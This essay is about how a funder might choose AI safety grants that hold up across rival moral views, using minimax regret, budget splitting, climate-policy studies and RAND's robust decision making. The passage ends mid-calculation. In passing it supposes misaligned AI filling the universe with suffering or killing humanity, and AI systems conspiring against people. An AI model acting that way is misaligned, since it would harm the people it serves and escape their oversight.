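# Choosing AI safety interventions that hold up across rival moral views

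## The decision, the moral views and the interventions

AI safety work aims to make the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence go better. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, law and diplomacy, and some work close to moral philosophy. The people who fund and do this work can agree about the dangers and still disagree about what "better" means, because they hold different moral views about who counts, what is good or bad for them, and what anyone may do to bring about good outcomes. An intervention is robust across moral views if it is worth supporting on all of them, or at least on all those a reasonable person would take seriously. Philosophers and policy modellers have proposed several ways to look for such interventions, but some writers doubt that any exist.

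A funder has $10 million to give away. Five people whose judgement she trusts could accept the same forecast of what her money would achieve and still disagree about how she should spend it. One thinks that nothing matters more than humanity reaching a long and splendid future. Another would give up much of that future to spare its unluckiest inhabitants. A third, a doctor, worries about the patients who will die waiting for cures. Her lawyer objects to anyone risking other people's lives without their consent, and her sister suspects that most of the victims will be animals or computer programs.

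Real funders face the same choice. In August 2026 EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement (which tries to find the most effective ways of helping others), launched the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million. It plans to give most of its grants to technical safety and governance, and a small minority to "flourishing futures" and digital sentience, the possibility that computer programs have experiences. Much larger sums may follow. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Any such split involves a judgement about values as well as about what works. A donor who expected most future minds to be digital, and who cared about them as much as about people, would be unlikely to give digital sentience only a small minority of the grants.

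### Uncertainty about facts and about values

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know every relevant fact, including that the tax would make people alive now worse off and would, on balance, benefit people living later. They still don't know whether to impose the tax because they don't know how to weigh future people against present ones.

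MacAskill and colleagues think that certainty about a moral view is rarely justified, so they would doubt a funder who said she wasn't uncertain and simply disagreed with some of her friends. They argue that ethics is hard, that equally thoughtful people reach different conclusions, and that people are overconfident in almost every field where anyone can check. In the psychological research they cite, subjects who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) likewise treats uncertainty as the rational response to disagreement about values. Even a funder who stayed certain would have a practical reason to learn what the rival views imply, since she has to work with the people who hold them.

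Deep uncertainty is a wider term, and usage varies. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the American research organisation's planning methods, it exists when experts or stakeholders don't know or can't agree on the right model of a system, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. The last of these overlaps with moral uncertainty. *How to build a campfire?* (2026), a study of group modelling workshops, also counts questions of justice among deep uncertainties. By contrast, the climate modellers Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel (2026), in *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty*, use "deep" for contested models and probabilities and "normative" for contested values. They argue that this distinction shows whether a deadlock calls for more evidence or for ethical deliberation.

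That separation is worth keeping for AI safety too, because a project can be robust to factual uncertainty and fragile to moral uncertainty, or the reverse. A refuge that would keep a few thousand people alive through almost any catastrophe is very robust to factual uncertainty, since it would work whether AI advances quickly or slowly and whichever company or country leads. But someone who expected the survivors' descendants to spread misery across the galaxy would regard a working refuge as a harm, so the refuge needs a moral argument in its favour. A reliable test for whether a computer program is in pain has the opposite problem. Few people on any moral view would object to having one, and those who think that programs can't matter would be indifferent. However, the test depends on a theory of consciousness that may be false, so it needs evidence.

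Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* lists decision-theoretic uncertainty alongside empirical and normative uncertainty. A funder who has made up her mind about the facts and her values might still not know whether to prefer a safe, modest gain to a tiny chance of an enormous one.

### Five moral views

On an upside-focused view, creating a large, flourishing future matters about as much as preventing a bad one. In such a future, vast numbers of people would live better lives than anyone has so far. People who hold this view count failing to reach it as a loss on that scale, even if nobody is left to experience the loss. Survival is therefore only part of what they care about. In Forethought's 2025 essay *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best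 feasible future. If we use 80% and 10% as round numbers and count extinction as zero, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise that to 10%, while making a surviving future as good as it could be would raise it to 80%. MacAskill grants that flourishing is probably the less tractable problem, and he observes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that altruists who think about the future mostly work on survival.

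People with suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Some think only suffering matters, while others also value happiness but think only a great deal of it could make up for agony. They often start from the idea that someone who would have been happy but never comes to exist misses nothing, while a being in torment has a complaint that someone ought to address. In a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel used the example of chickens in battery cages, whose lives people commonly think are so bad that it would be better if they never began.

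The same talk defines an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth. Even the whole of present-day factory farming falls below that threshold. An s-risk is also distinct from extinction, as the LessWrong forum's entry *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* shows with four cases. A misaligned AI, one whose goals depart from what people intended, might wipe out humanity and cause no suffering afterwards. It might instead fill the universe with beings in agony. It might do both, killing everyone and then simulating many suffering alien civilisations, or do neither and keep humans as pets. An s-risk could also occur in a future that is good for most of its inhabitants. If the population is large enough, severe suffering among one per cent of it would qualify, and many upside-focused people would still call that future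 a triumph. Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of a book on s-risks, thinks it is a mistake to define them by an unprecedented total of suffering.

A present-people view counts only, or mainly, the people who already exist. It is one form of what philosophers call a person-affecting view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what it implies for AI far more capable than any human. He compares building such an AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die. His simplest model compares launching the AI at once with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if the AI kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life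 expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means any x below about 97%. His later models add the option of waiting while safety research makes progress. Replying to critics of the paper's online version, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the present-people view all things considered, though it might be one component of a more plausible view.

Rights-based views concern what people may do to one another, and on these views good overall results do not excuse a violation. Their holders could object to a company that exposes everyone to a one-in-ten chance of death without consent, even if the expected benefits were huge. They could also object to a safety policy that relied on spying on innocent people. Risk is difficult for these views to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the problem of how a rule against ever killing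 an innocent person applies to an act with a minuscule chance of killing one. Forbidding every such act would rule out driving, but permitting such acts when the odds are good enough brings back much of the weighing that the rule was meant to exclude.

Finally, some people give great weight to animals or to digital minds. On this view, a future that looked wonderful for humans could be catastrophic for most of the minds in it. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Tobias Baumann founded with Magnus Vinding, works for a future with less suffering and takes all sentient beings into account, according to Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*. Much of the concern is about how many such minds there could be. Rozas argues that artificial sentient beings could be very cheap and profitable to create, and that experiments on astronomical numbers of them might be the cheapest way to obtain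 accurate data.

These views conflict only in some respects. The last is about who counts, so people can combine it with a focus on suffering, a hope for vast flourishing or a belief in rights. Priorities also depend on factual beliefs. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, but expects the future to contain far more suffering, would have much the same priorities as a suffering-focused person, even though their moral views differ.

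### Seven kinds of work

The funder has seven kinds of work to choose from.

- Preventing extinction means lowering the chance that everyone dies, whether an AI system kills people directly or helps somebody to build a weapon, such as an engineered virus, that does.
- Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue, and to find out when they don't.
- Slowing AI development covers everything from brief pauses before a release to the global ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want, which, as Bostrom describes it, would extend to computing infrastructure and to research on better algorithms.
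- Reducing conflict between AI systems includes cooperative AI. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes this as finding ways to stop systems that seem safe individually from producing bad outcomes when they interact with people or with each other.
- Preventing entrenched power means stopping a person, a company, a government or an AI system from gaining control that nobody could later undo. Lock-in is the general name for a state in which one set of values or rulers becomes very hard to displace.
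- Protecting moral reflection means keeping the time, freedom and institutions with which people can work out what is worth wanting. MacAskill's name for the goal is viatopia: in the words of a *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a temporary state from which society "can guide itself towards a near best future."
- Work on AI welfare investigates whether AI systems can be harmed or benefited, and how people should treat them if they can.

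These headings overlap. A treaty that slowed development might also prevent a war and give researchers more time to work on alignment, and one grant could reasonably fall under three headings.

### Size, rank and sign

Two moral views can disagree about the size, rank or sign of an intervention's value. Suppose every intervention has a score on each view, where zero is the value of leaving the money unspent. If an intervention scores 90 on the first view and 5 on the second, the views agree that it is worthwhile but disagree about the size of its benefit. If a competing intervention scores 60 on the first view and 20 on the second, the views also disagree about rank, and so about which intervention should get the money first, although both still beat doing nothing. If an intervention scores 40 on the first view and −40 on the second, the views disagree about sign, and people who hold the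 second view would consider its success a harm.

These disagreements call for different amounts of information. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish moral theories by the kind of scale they provide. An ordinal theory only ranks options from best to worst, so any set of numbers that keeps the order represents it equally well. An interval-scale theory also measures how much better one option is than another, much as a thermometer measures differences in temperature. Multiplying all its scores by a positive number k, or adding the same constant to each, loses no information. Comparing the size of scores across two such theories is harder, because each can have its own k. A score of 90 on one view is bigger than a score of 5 on another only if the two share a unit, and philosophers dispute when, if ever, they do.

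Most of this trouble does not affect the sign of a project's value. If "spend nothing" is one of the options, a harmful project is one that ranks below it. Identifying one requires only a ranking of the options, and no choice of k or c changes whether a project ranks above or below "spend nothing".

Sign matters most for robustness largely because a funder can sometimes act on it without settling any moral question. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral importance but isn't sure. She should order the risotto, because it is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't. She needn't decide how likely it is that animals matter, or how much. Likewise, if a project is better than nothing on some views and worse on none, the funder can know that supporting it beats leaving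 the money in the bank. If it is better than nothing on some views and worse on others, the funder has to decide how much confidence each view deserves and how to compare a gain on one with a loss on another, which her friends cannot agree about. A bigger budget doesn't help, because every extra dollar does more harm on some view. Donors can also cancel each other out. If one spends $5 million promoting a policy and another spends $5 million blocking it, both would probably have done better to put the money into something that each valued even slightly.

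The facts can overturn agreement about sign, because whether a project does more good than harm on a given view depends on its effects, and a funder may be quite unsure of those even when she is sure of her values. Agreement also depends on the zero point, and leaving the money unspent is a lenient one for a funder with a fixed budget, who is always choosing one project over another. If she required only that nobody object, she could spend the whole $10 million on pleasant conferences, and on some of the views she was trying to respect, failing to do more good would be as serious as doing harm.

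## Choosing what no moral view would much regret

Suppose the funder now looks for a project that none of her friends would much regret, rather than one they would all rank first. The statistician Leonard Savage formalized this idea in 1951 as a rule called minimax regret. The economist Charles Manski has since developed it for public policy. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) describes how planners in Great Britain use it to decide how much electricity capacity to buy years ahead.

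Regret, in the technical sense used here, is how far an option's score on a given moral view falls below the score of the best option available. The rule is to find each option's largest regret on any view and then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

The table below applies the rule to three of the funder's seven kinds of work, using fictional scores. Leaving the money unspent still scores zero, and the regret is in brackets after each score.

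| Option | Upside-focused | Suffering-focused | Present-people | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction prevention | 100 (0) | −60 (160) | 40 (60) | 160 |
| Alignment | 90 (10) | 40 (60) | 100 (0) | 60 |
| Conflict reduction | 60 (40) | 100 (0) | 60 (40) | 40 |

The suffering-focused friend thinks preventing extinction does harm, and on her view choosing it over conflict reduction would lose 160 points. Choosing conflict reduction loses no more than 40 points on any friend's view. This is the smallest maximum regret of any option, so conflict reduction wins, even though it comes last on the upside-focused view and only one friend ranks it first.

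In symbols, let w(c, v) be the score of option c on moral view v. The regret of c on v is

r(c, v) = max over all options d of w(d, v) − w(c, v),

and the rule chooses the c that minimises the maximum of r(c, v) over all the views. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the same formula with "states of nature" (possible truths about the world) where this one has moral views. Computer scientists have made a similar substitution. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes a system that must choose for a user whose preferences it only partly knows. It picks the decision that would turn out least badly if an adversary could choose the user's preferences from the possible ones. The comparison isn't perfect, since such a user has real preferences that further questions could reveal. More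 questions would tell the funder only that her friends disagree.

### Regret and the worst case

The rule's main attraction is that the funder needs no credences. She may have no idea whether to be 20% or 60% confident in a suffering-focused view, and any figure she chose would be hard to defend to the friends it disadvantaged. Manski offers the rule to decision makers who can't credibly assign probabilities to the possibilities they face. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, add the practical reason that public bodies whose decisions can enrich or ruin particular firms want a clear procedure to protect them from suspicions of favouritism. A grantmaker whose donors hold different moral views is in much the same position.

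Maximin, an older and simpler rule, doesn't need credences either. It chooses the option whose worst score is highest. In the table, the worst scores are −60, 40 and 60, so maximin also selects conflict reduction. But suppose the funder consults one more friend, who cares about almost nothing except historic buildings. AI safety work barely affects these, so he scores the three options 0, 1 and 0. The worst scores are now −60, 1 and 0, and maximin switches to alignment because of a one-point difference in the scores of a friend who hardly cares which option the funder chooses. His regrets are only 1, 0 and 1, so minimax regret still selects conflict reduction.

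Anderson and Zachary give the best reason for preferring minimax regret to maximin. If every plan does badly in a disaster, maximin chooses the one that does very slightly less badly there, even if that means giving up large gains in every other scenario. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret did slightly better, with an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for maximin.

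Maximin can also make change impossible. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows how well off everyone is under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner learns from a vote how many people would be better off under a new policy, but not by how much. The winners could gain very little and the losers could lose a great deal, so a planner using maximin keeps the current policy whatever the result of the vote. A planner using minimax regret adopts the new policy if the proportion of people who would gain exceeds average welfare under the current one.

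Minimax regret also suits moral views measured on interval scales, where the zero point is arbitrary. Zachary shows that adding a constant to all the costs in one scenario can change the maximin choice but never the minimax-regret choice. So the funder needn't ask how good each friend thinks the world is already, only how much difference her choice would make to it.

*Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) describes an option with a small largest regret as "uniformly near-optimal across all states." Suppose the best option scores 100. If the funder could find a project with a largest regret of 2 or 3 points, she could stop worrying about which friend was right. A largest regret of 40 would be much less reassuring.

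### Dividing the budget

She can bring the largest regret below 40 if she can split the budget between projects. Assume returns are constant, so that half the money does half as much good or harm. If she moves a share *a* of the budget from conflict reduction to alignment, the upside-focused regret falls from 40 to 40 − 30*a*, and the suffering-focused regret rises from 0 to 60*a*. The two are equal when *a* is 4/9, which means giving about $4.4 million to alignment and $5.6 million to conflict reduction. The regret is then 26.7 on both of these views and 22.2 on the present-people view, so all three friends would score the result at 73 or more out of 100. Extinction prevention gets nothing, because funding it would lower the suffering-focused score too much for the points it would add on the upside-focused view.

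Manski defends splitting on general grounds. Putting everything into either A or B risks the whole loss that follows if the other was better. Splitting guarantees some loss but makes the worst possible loss smaller. Governments often can't split because, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes, laws or norms may require them to treat similar people alike. The funder has no such duty towards research fields.

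*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a simple formula for two options. Let M₁ be the largest amount by which the first option can beat the second, and M₂ the largest amount by which the second can beat the first. If the planner must choose one, the lowest achievable maximum regret is the smaller of M₁ and M₂. If she can mix them, it is M₁M₂/(M₁ + M₂). Alignment beats conflict reduction by at most 40, on the present-people view, and loses to it by at most 60, on the suffering-focused view. If these were the only two options, mixing them would therefore reduce the largest regret from 40 to 24.

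The split also casts some doubt on the idea that the rule needs no credences. Anderson and Zachary cite a result by Shapiro and Kleywegt about problems in which the options vary continuously, as they do when money is divisible. Under suitable conditions, the minimax solution also maximises expected value under a particular set of probabilities. In this example they are 2/3 for the upside-focused view, 1/3 for the suffering-focused view and zero for the present-people view. With those weights, alignment and conflict reduction tie at 73.3, and extinction prevention scores 46.7. The funder never chose these probabilities and might strongly object to the zero, since her grants would be the same if she left out the present-people view entirely.

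This is typical of the method. Zachary proves that when the decision is a single quantity, such as how much capacity to buy, and costs are convex, two extreme scenarios determine the answer. The others matter only if one becomes more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary extend this to decisions with n dimensions, where n + 1 scenarios are enough. They argue that a planner who uses the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often ends up relying on an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Likewise, a funder who consults twenty moral views may find that two or three of them determine her whole budget.

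### Scales and menus

Adding a constant to every score in a column doesn't affect which option minimax regret selects, but multiplying the scores can. If the funder halves every score in the suffering-focused column, which an interval scale allows, the largest regrets become 80 for extinction prevention, 30 for alignment and 40 for conflict reduction. Alignment now wins, as it does whenever the column's scores shrink to less than two-thirds of their original values.

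The original table gives each friend's favourite project a score of 100, which assumes that all three have the same amount at stake. The suffering-focused friend might reply that agony matters more than anything on the other two lists. Weighing views by credence also requires putting them on one scale, so this difficulty doesn't favour that approach. But a funder can't avoid the comparison by refusing to state credences. Dividing the budget softens the effect, since halving the column raises alignment's share from 4/9 to 2/3 rather than moving the whole budget at once.

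The choice also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the funder considers a programme to speed up the settlement of space, which scores 130, −80 and 0. Its largest regret is 180, so it loses badly. But it raises the best score on the upside-focused view from 100 to 130, which adds 30 to every other option's regret on that view. Conflict reduction's largest regret rises from 40 to 70, while alignment's stays at 60. The funder should therefore switch to alignment because of a programme she won't fund. If she is dividing her money, alignment's share rises from 4/9 to 7/9, and the space programme still gets nothing.

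Zachary calls this feature of the rule "dubious", and it lets people manipulate the result. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option which is strictly the best in at least one scenario can be made to win by adding a suitable rival. An advocate of extinction prevention could propose an even more extravagant space programme, scored 260, −80 and 0. Extinction prevention, originally the worst of the three by a wide margin, would then come first with a largest regret of 160, compared with 170 for alignment, 180 for the new programme and 200 for conflict reduction.

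It seems strange that the choice between alignment and conflict reduction should change when nobody's opinion of either has. A defender of the rule could reply, with some justification, that the menu is relevant because it reveals how much the upside-focused friend is giving up. But there are limits on when a new option can change the choice. Anderson and Zachary report a set of axioms, due to Jörg Stoye, that together imply minimax regret. One of them is that a new option can't change the choice among the old ones if, in every scenario, some old option is at least as good as it. The funder can therefore ignore most late additions and examine closely any that would beat every existing option on some view. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one would also make this kind of manipulation harder.

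Anderson and Zachary also consider rules that minimise some continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. They prove that, with at least three options, any such rule that never lets a third option affect the choice between two others amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A funder who wants to use regrets without credences therefore has to accept that a third option can sometimes affect the choice between two others.

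She should at least apply the rule to the whole budget at once. Anderson and Zachary give an example with two identical projects, which also works with moral views. On one view each project loses 3 points, and on the other each gains 4. If she considers either project alone, she should fund it, because the largest regret is 3 if she funds it and 4 if she rejects it. If she considers them together, the largest regret is 6 if she funds both, 8 if she funds neither, and 4 if she funds only one. A committee using the rule would therefore approve both projects if it read the applications separately, but only one if it read them together.

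### Trials in climate policy

The closest thing to a full trial of the rule on a moral disagreement comes from climate economics. Economists use a discount rate to give less weight to costs and benefits that come later, so a lower rate supports faster cuts in emissions. In a standard formula the rate is ρ + ηg, where g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ is how much less a generation's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future, and η measures how strongly the analyst favours equality between rich and poor generations. Choosing ρ and η requires ethical judgement, while g is a factual matter. The economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern reached very different conclusions about climate policy largely because Nordhaus set ρ at 3% and Stern set it at 0.1%.

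In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad combined seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, with six climate models to get 42 possible versions of the truth. They worked out the best path of emissions cuts for each version, then calculated the regret of all 42 paths, and of making no cuts, in every version. They repeated this for nine combinations of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

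A path designed for a 2% discount rate won each time. In seven of the nine cases, it kept peak warming below 2°C even on the most sensitive climate model. With middling costs and damages, its largest regret was 0.273, compared with about 4.7 to 13.5 for paths designed for a 7% rate and 44.2 for making no cuts. DeCanio and colleagues suggest that people with incompatible values might accept such a policy because it limits the worst loss any of them would suffer by their own standards. They call it a "consensus-building mechanism", but concede that sharp disagreement within a population may call for a model of political conflict instead of a single planner.

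The result is impressively consistent, but it depends on the units. DeCanio and colleagues measure regret in present values, and distant damage has a far larger present value at a 1% discount rate than at 7%. With one set of assumptions, making no cuts would cost 42% of the present value of future world output at a 1% rate, and 0.79% at 5%. The largest potential regrets in the table therefore belong to people who care most about future generations, and a low-rate policy protects them from those regrets. As with the halved column, a different common scale might have produced a different winner.

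The consensus would also probably not include everyone. Suppose someone believes that the right discount rate is 7% and that the Beijing Climate Center's model is correct. In the case with middling costs and damages, the winning path then has a regret of 0.194, and making no cuts has a regret of 0.038. That person would consider the recommended policy worse than nothing, so the disagreement about sign remains. The rule still selects the policy because 0.194 is small compared with the losses that someone with a 1% discount rate fears. Similarly, if the AI funder scored her options by the number of lives affected, the views that count trillions of future beings would determine her budget, and her doctor friend's concern for patients would barely affect it.

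A larger study applies the rule mainly to uncertainty about facts. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining five accounts of future population and growth, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions and five of the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model, then tested every policy in all 100 models. The policy whose largest regret was smallest reached zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the policies took longer, and 30% had still not reached zero by 2100. Under the policy chosen by the rule, peak warming averaged 2.2°C and ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all pairings of policy and model, it reached as much as 5°C.

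In the models, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount produced four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount less than the ideal. The largest regret was fifteen times as high. Much of this difference came from the possibility that warming permanently slows economic growth. Minimax regret favours caution here because the worst disasters in the models come from emitting too much. It would favour bolder choices in cases where the worst disasters came from too much caution.

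Rennels and colleagues also computed a policy that treats all 100 models as equally likely and maximises average welfare. It reached zero emissions nearly thirty years later, and they attribute the difference to aversion to regret. That explanation is not quite convincing, because minimising average regret also led to zero emissions in 2050. Minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare, as Anderson and Zachary point out for costs, so both should select the same policy from the same set of options. But the policy with the lowest average regret had to be one of the 100 candidates, while the equal-weights policy came from a separate optimisation, so at least part of the difference may be due to the options available.

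The study also covers values only briefly. It includes a higher discount rate only as a check, and its main findings hold at that rate. Its policies never change as people learn more, which would be a serious limitation for AI, where a funder can revise her grants every year.

### Is the rule too cautious?

Minimax regret is extremely averse to ambiguity, the decision theorists' term for uncertainty without probabilities. Every view on the list counts fully, however little reason there is to believe it. Suppose the funder hears of a small sect that believes machines commit an abomination whenever they bargain with each other. The sect scores conflict reduction at −200 and the other two projects at 0. Conflict reduction's largest regret becomes 200, so minimax regret now favors alignment, even if the funder thinks the sect has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Counting every view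 fully could also make her give up an enormous benefit on a view she finds very convincing, or accept a likely harm to avoid an unlikely one.

*The Scenario Culture* (2019) similarly criticizes British energy planning, where the National Grid justified the method partly by saying that people tend to avoid regret. The paper argues that sparing decision makers discomfort is a poor basis for a decision, and that the method does not distinguish likely scenarios from unlikely ones. DeCanio and colleagues are right that minimax regret is less conservative than maximin, but maximin is extremely conservative. Manski claims only that when no option is at least as good as the others in every state, nobody can call a choice optimal, and a decision rule can at most make it reasonable.

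The usual reply to the objection is that the funder should leave out implausible cases. Manski requires the list of possibilities to be credible and expects research to provide at least part of its basis. Planners can search systematically for the factual cases that matter, for example through scenario discovery, a statistical search for the conditions under which a plan fails. But evidence rules out climate models more easily than moral views. The funder can easily exclude the sect, but it is harder to say whether she should keep a view to which she gives a 3% chance. Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, and a view just above it would have as much influence as the one she finds most convincing, while a view just below it would have none. She would also be using credences after all, if only rough ones.

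Anderson and Zachary suggest a more gradual remedy. The planner states what she is willing to say about the probabilities, such as that one scenario is no more likely than another. She then finds the option with the lowest expected regret under the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement. Suppose the funder will say only that the suffering-focused view is no more likely to be right than the upside-focused one. The worst case for alignment is then a probability of 50% for each of those two views, which gives an expected regret of 35. The worst case for conflict reduction is still 40, so this one weak judgement reverses the original choice. If she is dividing her budget, however, the judgement changes nothing, because the 4/9 split already corresponds to weights of 2/3 and 1/3. This is another reason to prefer the split, which is also less sensitive to changes of scale.

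A more permissive rule excludes only options that are clearly bad. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* recommends avoiding any portfolio that is worse than another on some plausible worldview and no better on any, where a worldview includes factual as well as moral beliefs. This rule needs no common scale, and adding a useless option doesn't change which of the others it excludes. People who reject minimax regret as too cautious can still accept it. Because it applies to whole portfolios, it also excludes slightly more than it seems to. An even split between extinction prevention and conflict reduction would score 80, 20 and 50 on the three views, and alignment alone scores higher on all of them. The funder can therefore reject that split, as well as leaving the money in the bank. She can't reject putting all the money into any one of the three projects,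 because each is the best option on one of the views.

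## Testing plans against many combinations of facts and values

The funder's regret table contains nine scores, and she can't be sure of any of them. Halving one column changed which project came first. She could try thousands of tables instead of looking for the correct one, and record when each project does badly. Planners at RAND have used roughly this method, which they call robust decision making, since the 1990s on problems from weapons buying to water supply.

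The method grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s over computer simulations of combat. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics asked what use insight was from a model that nobody trusted to predict anything. Robust decision making is a fairly good response to this objection, because a simulation too crude to forecast a war can still help planners find the assumptions their plan depends on.

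### Running the analysis backward

Planners usually agree on a forecast and then choose the plan that suits it best. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) warn that people who can't agree on a forecast may argue about it and never reach the decision, while people who do agree may choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong. In robust decision making, planners run the analysis "backward" by starting with a plan and searching for the futures in which it would fail.

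Planners first list their options, the uncertainties they can't control and the measures by which they will judge success. They also choose a model, usually a computer simulation, that connects the three. An analyst then runs the model hundreds or thousands of times, each time combining one plan with one set of assumptions about the uncertainties. The analyst looks for what the runs in which a plan fails have in common, and the planners can use this to repair the plan and run everything again. They stop when further repairs no longer seem worth the trouble.

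The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, went through this cycle with RAND's help. Its 25-year plan, adopted in 2005, relied on far more groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change. RAND's analysts tested the plan in 200 cases, which differed in climate, in the cost of imported water and in how well the agency met its own targets. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

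Only three of the six uncertain inputs mattered. The plan failed if rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. Any one of these changes alone would have done little harm.

The agency could therefore make specific changes to its plan. If it kept the same early investments but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acted whenever the gap passed a set limit, failures fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years reduced them to 25. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out, so the agency accepted the one with 25 failures.

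Lempert and colleagues report that the process won support for the plan even from customers who doubted climate change. They were describing their own work, and there are still few evaluations of the method in use. But the funder needs this kind of agreement, because her friends could accept the same grants for different reasons. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) likewise presents such methods as a way for experts to inform "value-laden decisions" when predictions would undermine trust.

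### Finding what the failures have in common

Analysts call the search for common features "scenario discovery" and often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) to do it. Suppose every simulated case is a dot on a chart with one axis for each uncertain input, and the failures are red. PRIM starts with a box around all the dots. It tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the dots, from each side of the box, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of red dots inside. It then repeats this on each smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut removes so few dots that one poor cut does limited damage.

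The analyst ends up with a series of shrinking boxes and has to choose one. Two measures help:

density = failures inside the box ÷ all cases inside the box

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

A box with high density is a reliable warning because most of the cases in it are failures, while a box with high coverage leaves few failures outside it. Smaller boxes tend to have higher density but lower coverage, so the analyst has to balance the two. She also wants a box that limits only two or three inputs, because decision-makers need to understand and debate it.

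The finished box is a hypothesis about when a plan fails, and analysts can test it by searching for counterexamples. An early study by Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 simulated futures. The combination had low regret in most of them. Taxes alone did better only if climate damage was small, or if markets adopted new technology smoothly without help. These conclusions rested on a few of the model's 30 uncertain inputs, so the researchers had a computer search the others for futures that would contradict them. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

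### Sampling moral weights

The uncertain inputs can include future political choices as well as facts about nature. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that helped insurers cover terrorist attacks, and whether renewal would cost taxpayers money. That depended partly on how much future Congresses would compensate property owners without insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. As Lempert and colleagues describe, RAND's analysts instead let the payment vary from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other inputs. The result depended most on the payment and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the guarantee saved taxpayers money over most of the range. The two agencies would have reached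 the opposite conclusion under almost any assumption except zero payment.

The funder can treat moral weights in the same way. She can vary the weight of the suffering-focused scores and see where her choice changes, without first deciding how much they should count. The method's founders had something like this in mind. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) quotes the founders' 2003 definition of a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, "using different value measures".

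She multiplies every score in the suffering-focused column by a number k, which she draws uniformly from the range 0 to 2. The column has no effect at k = 0, is unchanged at k = 1 and counts double at k = 2.

She also has a factual worry, that research that helps AI systems bargain with each other might also help them conspire against people. If it did, she thinks conflict reduction would score −20 on the upside-focused view instead of 60. If q is the chance of this backfire, the expected score is 60(1 − q) − 20q, or 60 − 80q. She draws q uniformly from 0 to 0.5. For simplicity, she leaves the other scores unchanged, though subtracting 80q from the present-people score as well would not change any of the results below.

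Conflict reduction's largest regret is now 40 + 80q. Alignment's is 60k, except when k is so small that its 10 points of regret on the upside-focused view matter more. Extinction prevention always does worse than alignment. So alignment has the smallest maximum regret when

60k < 40 + 80q.

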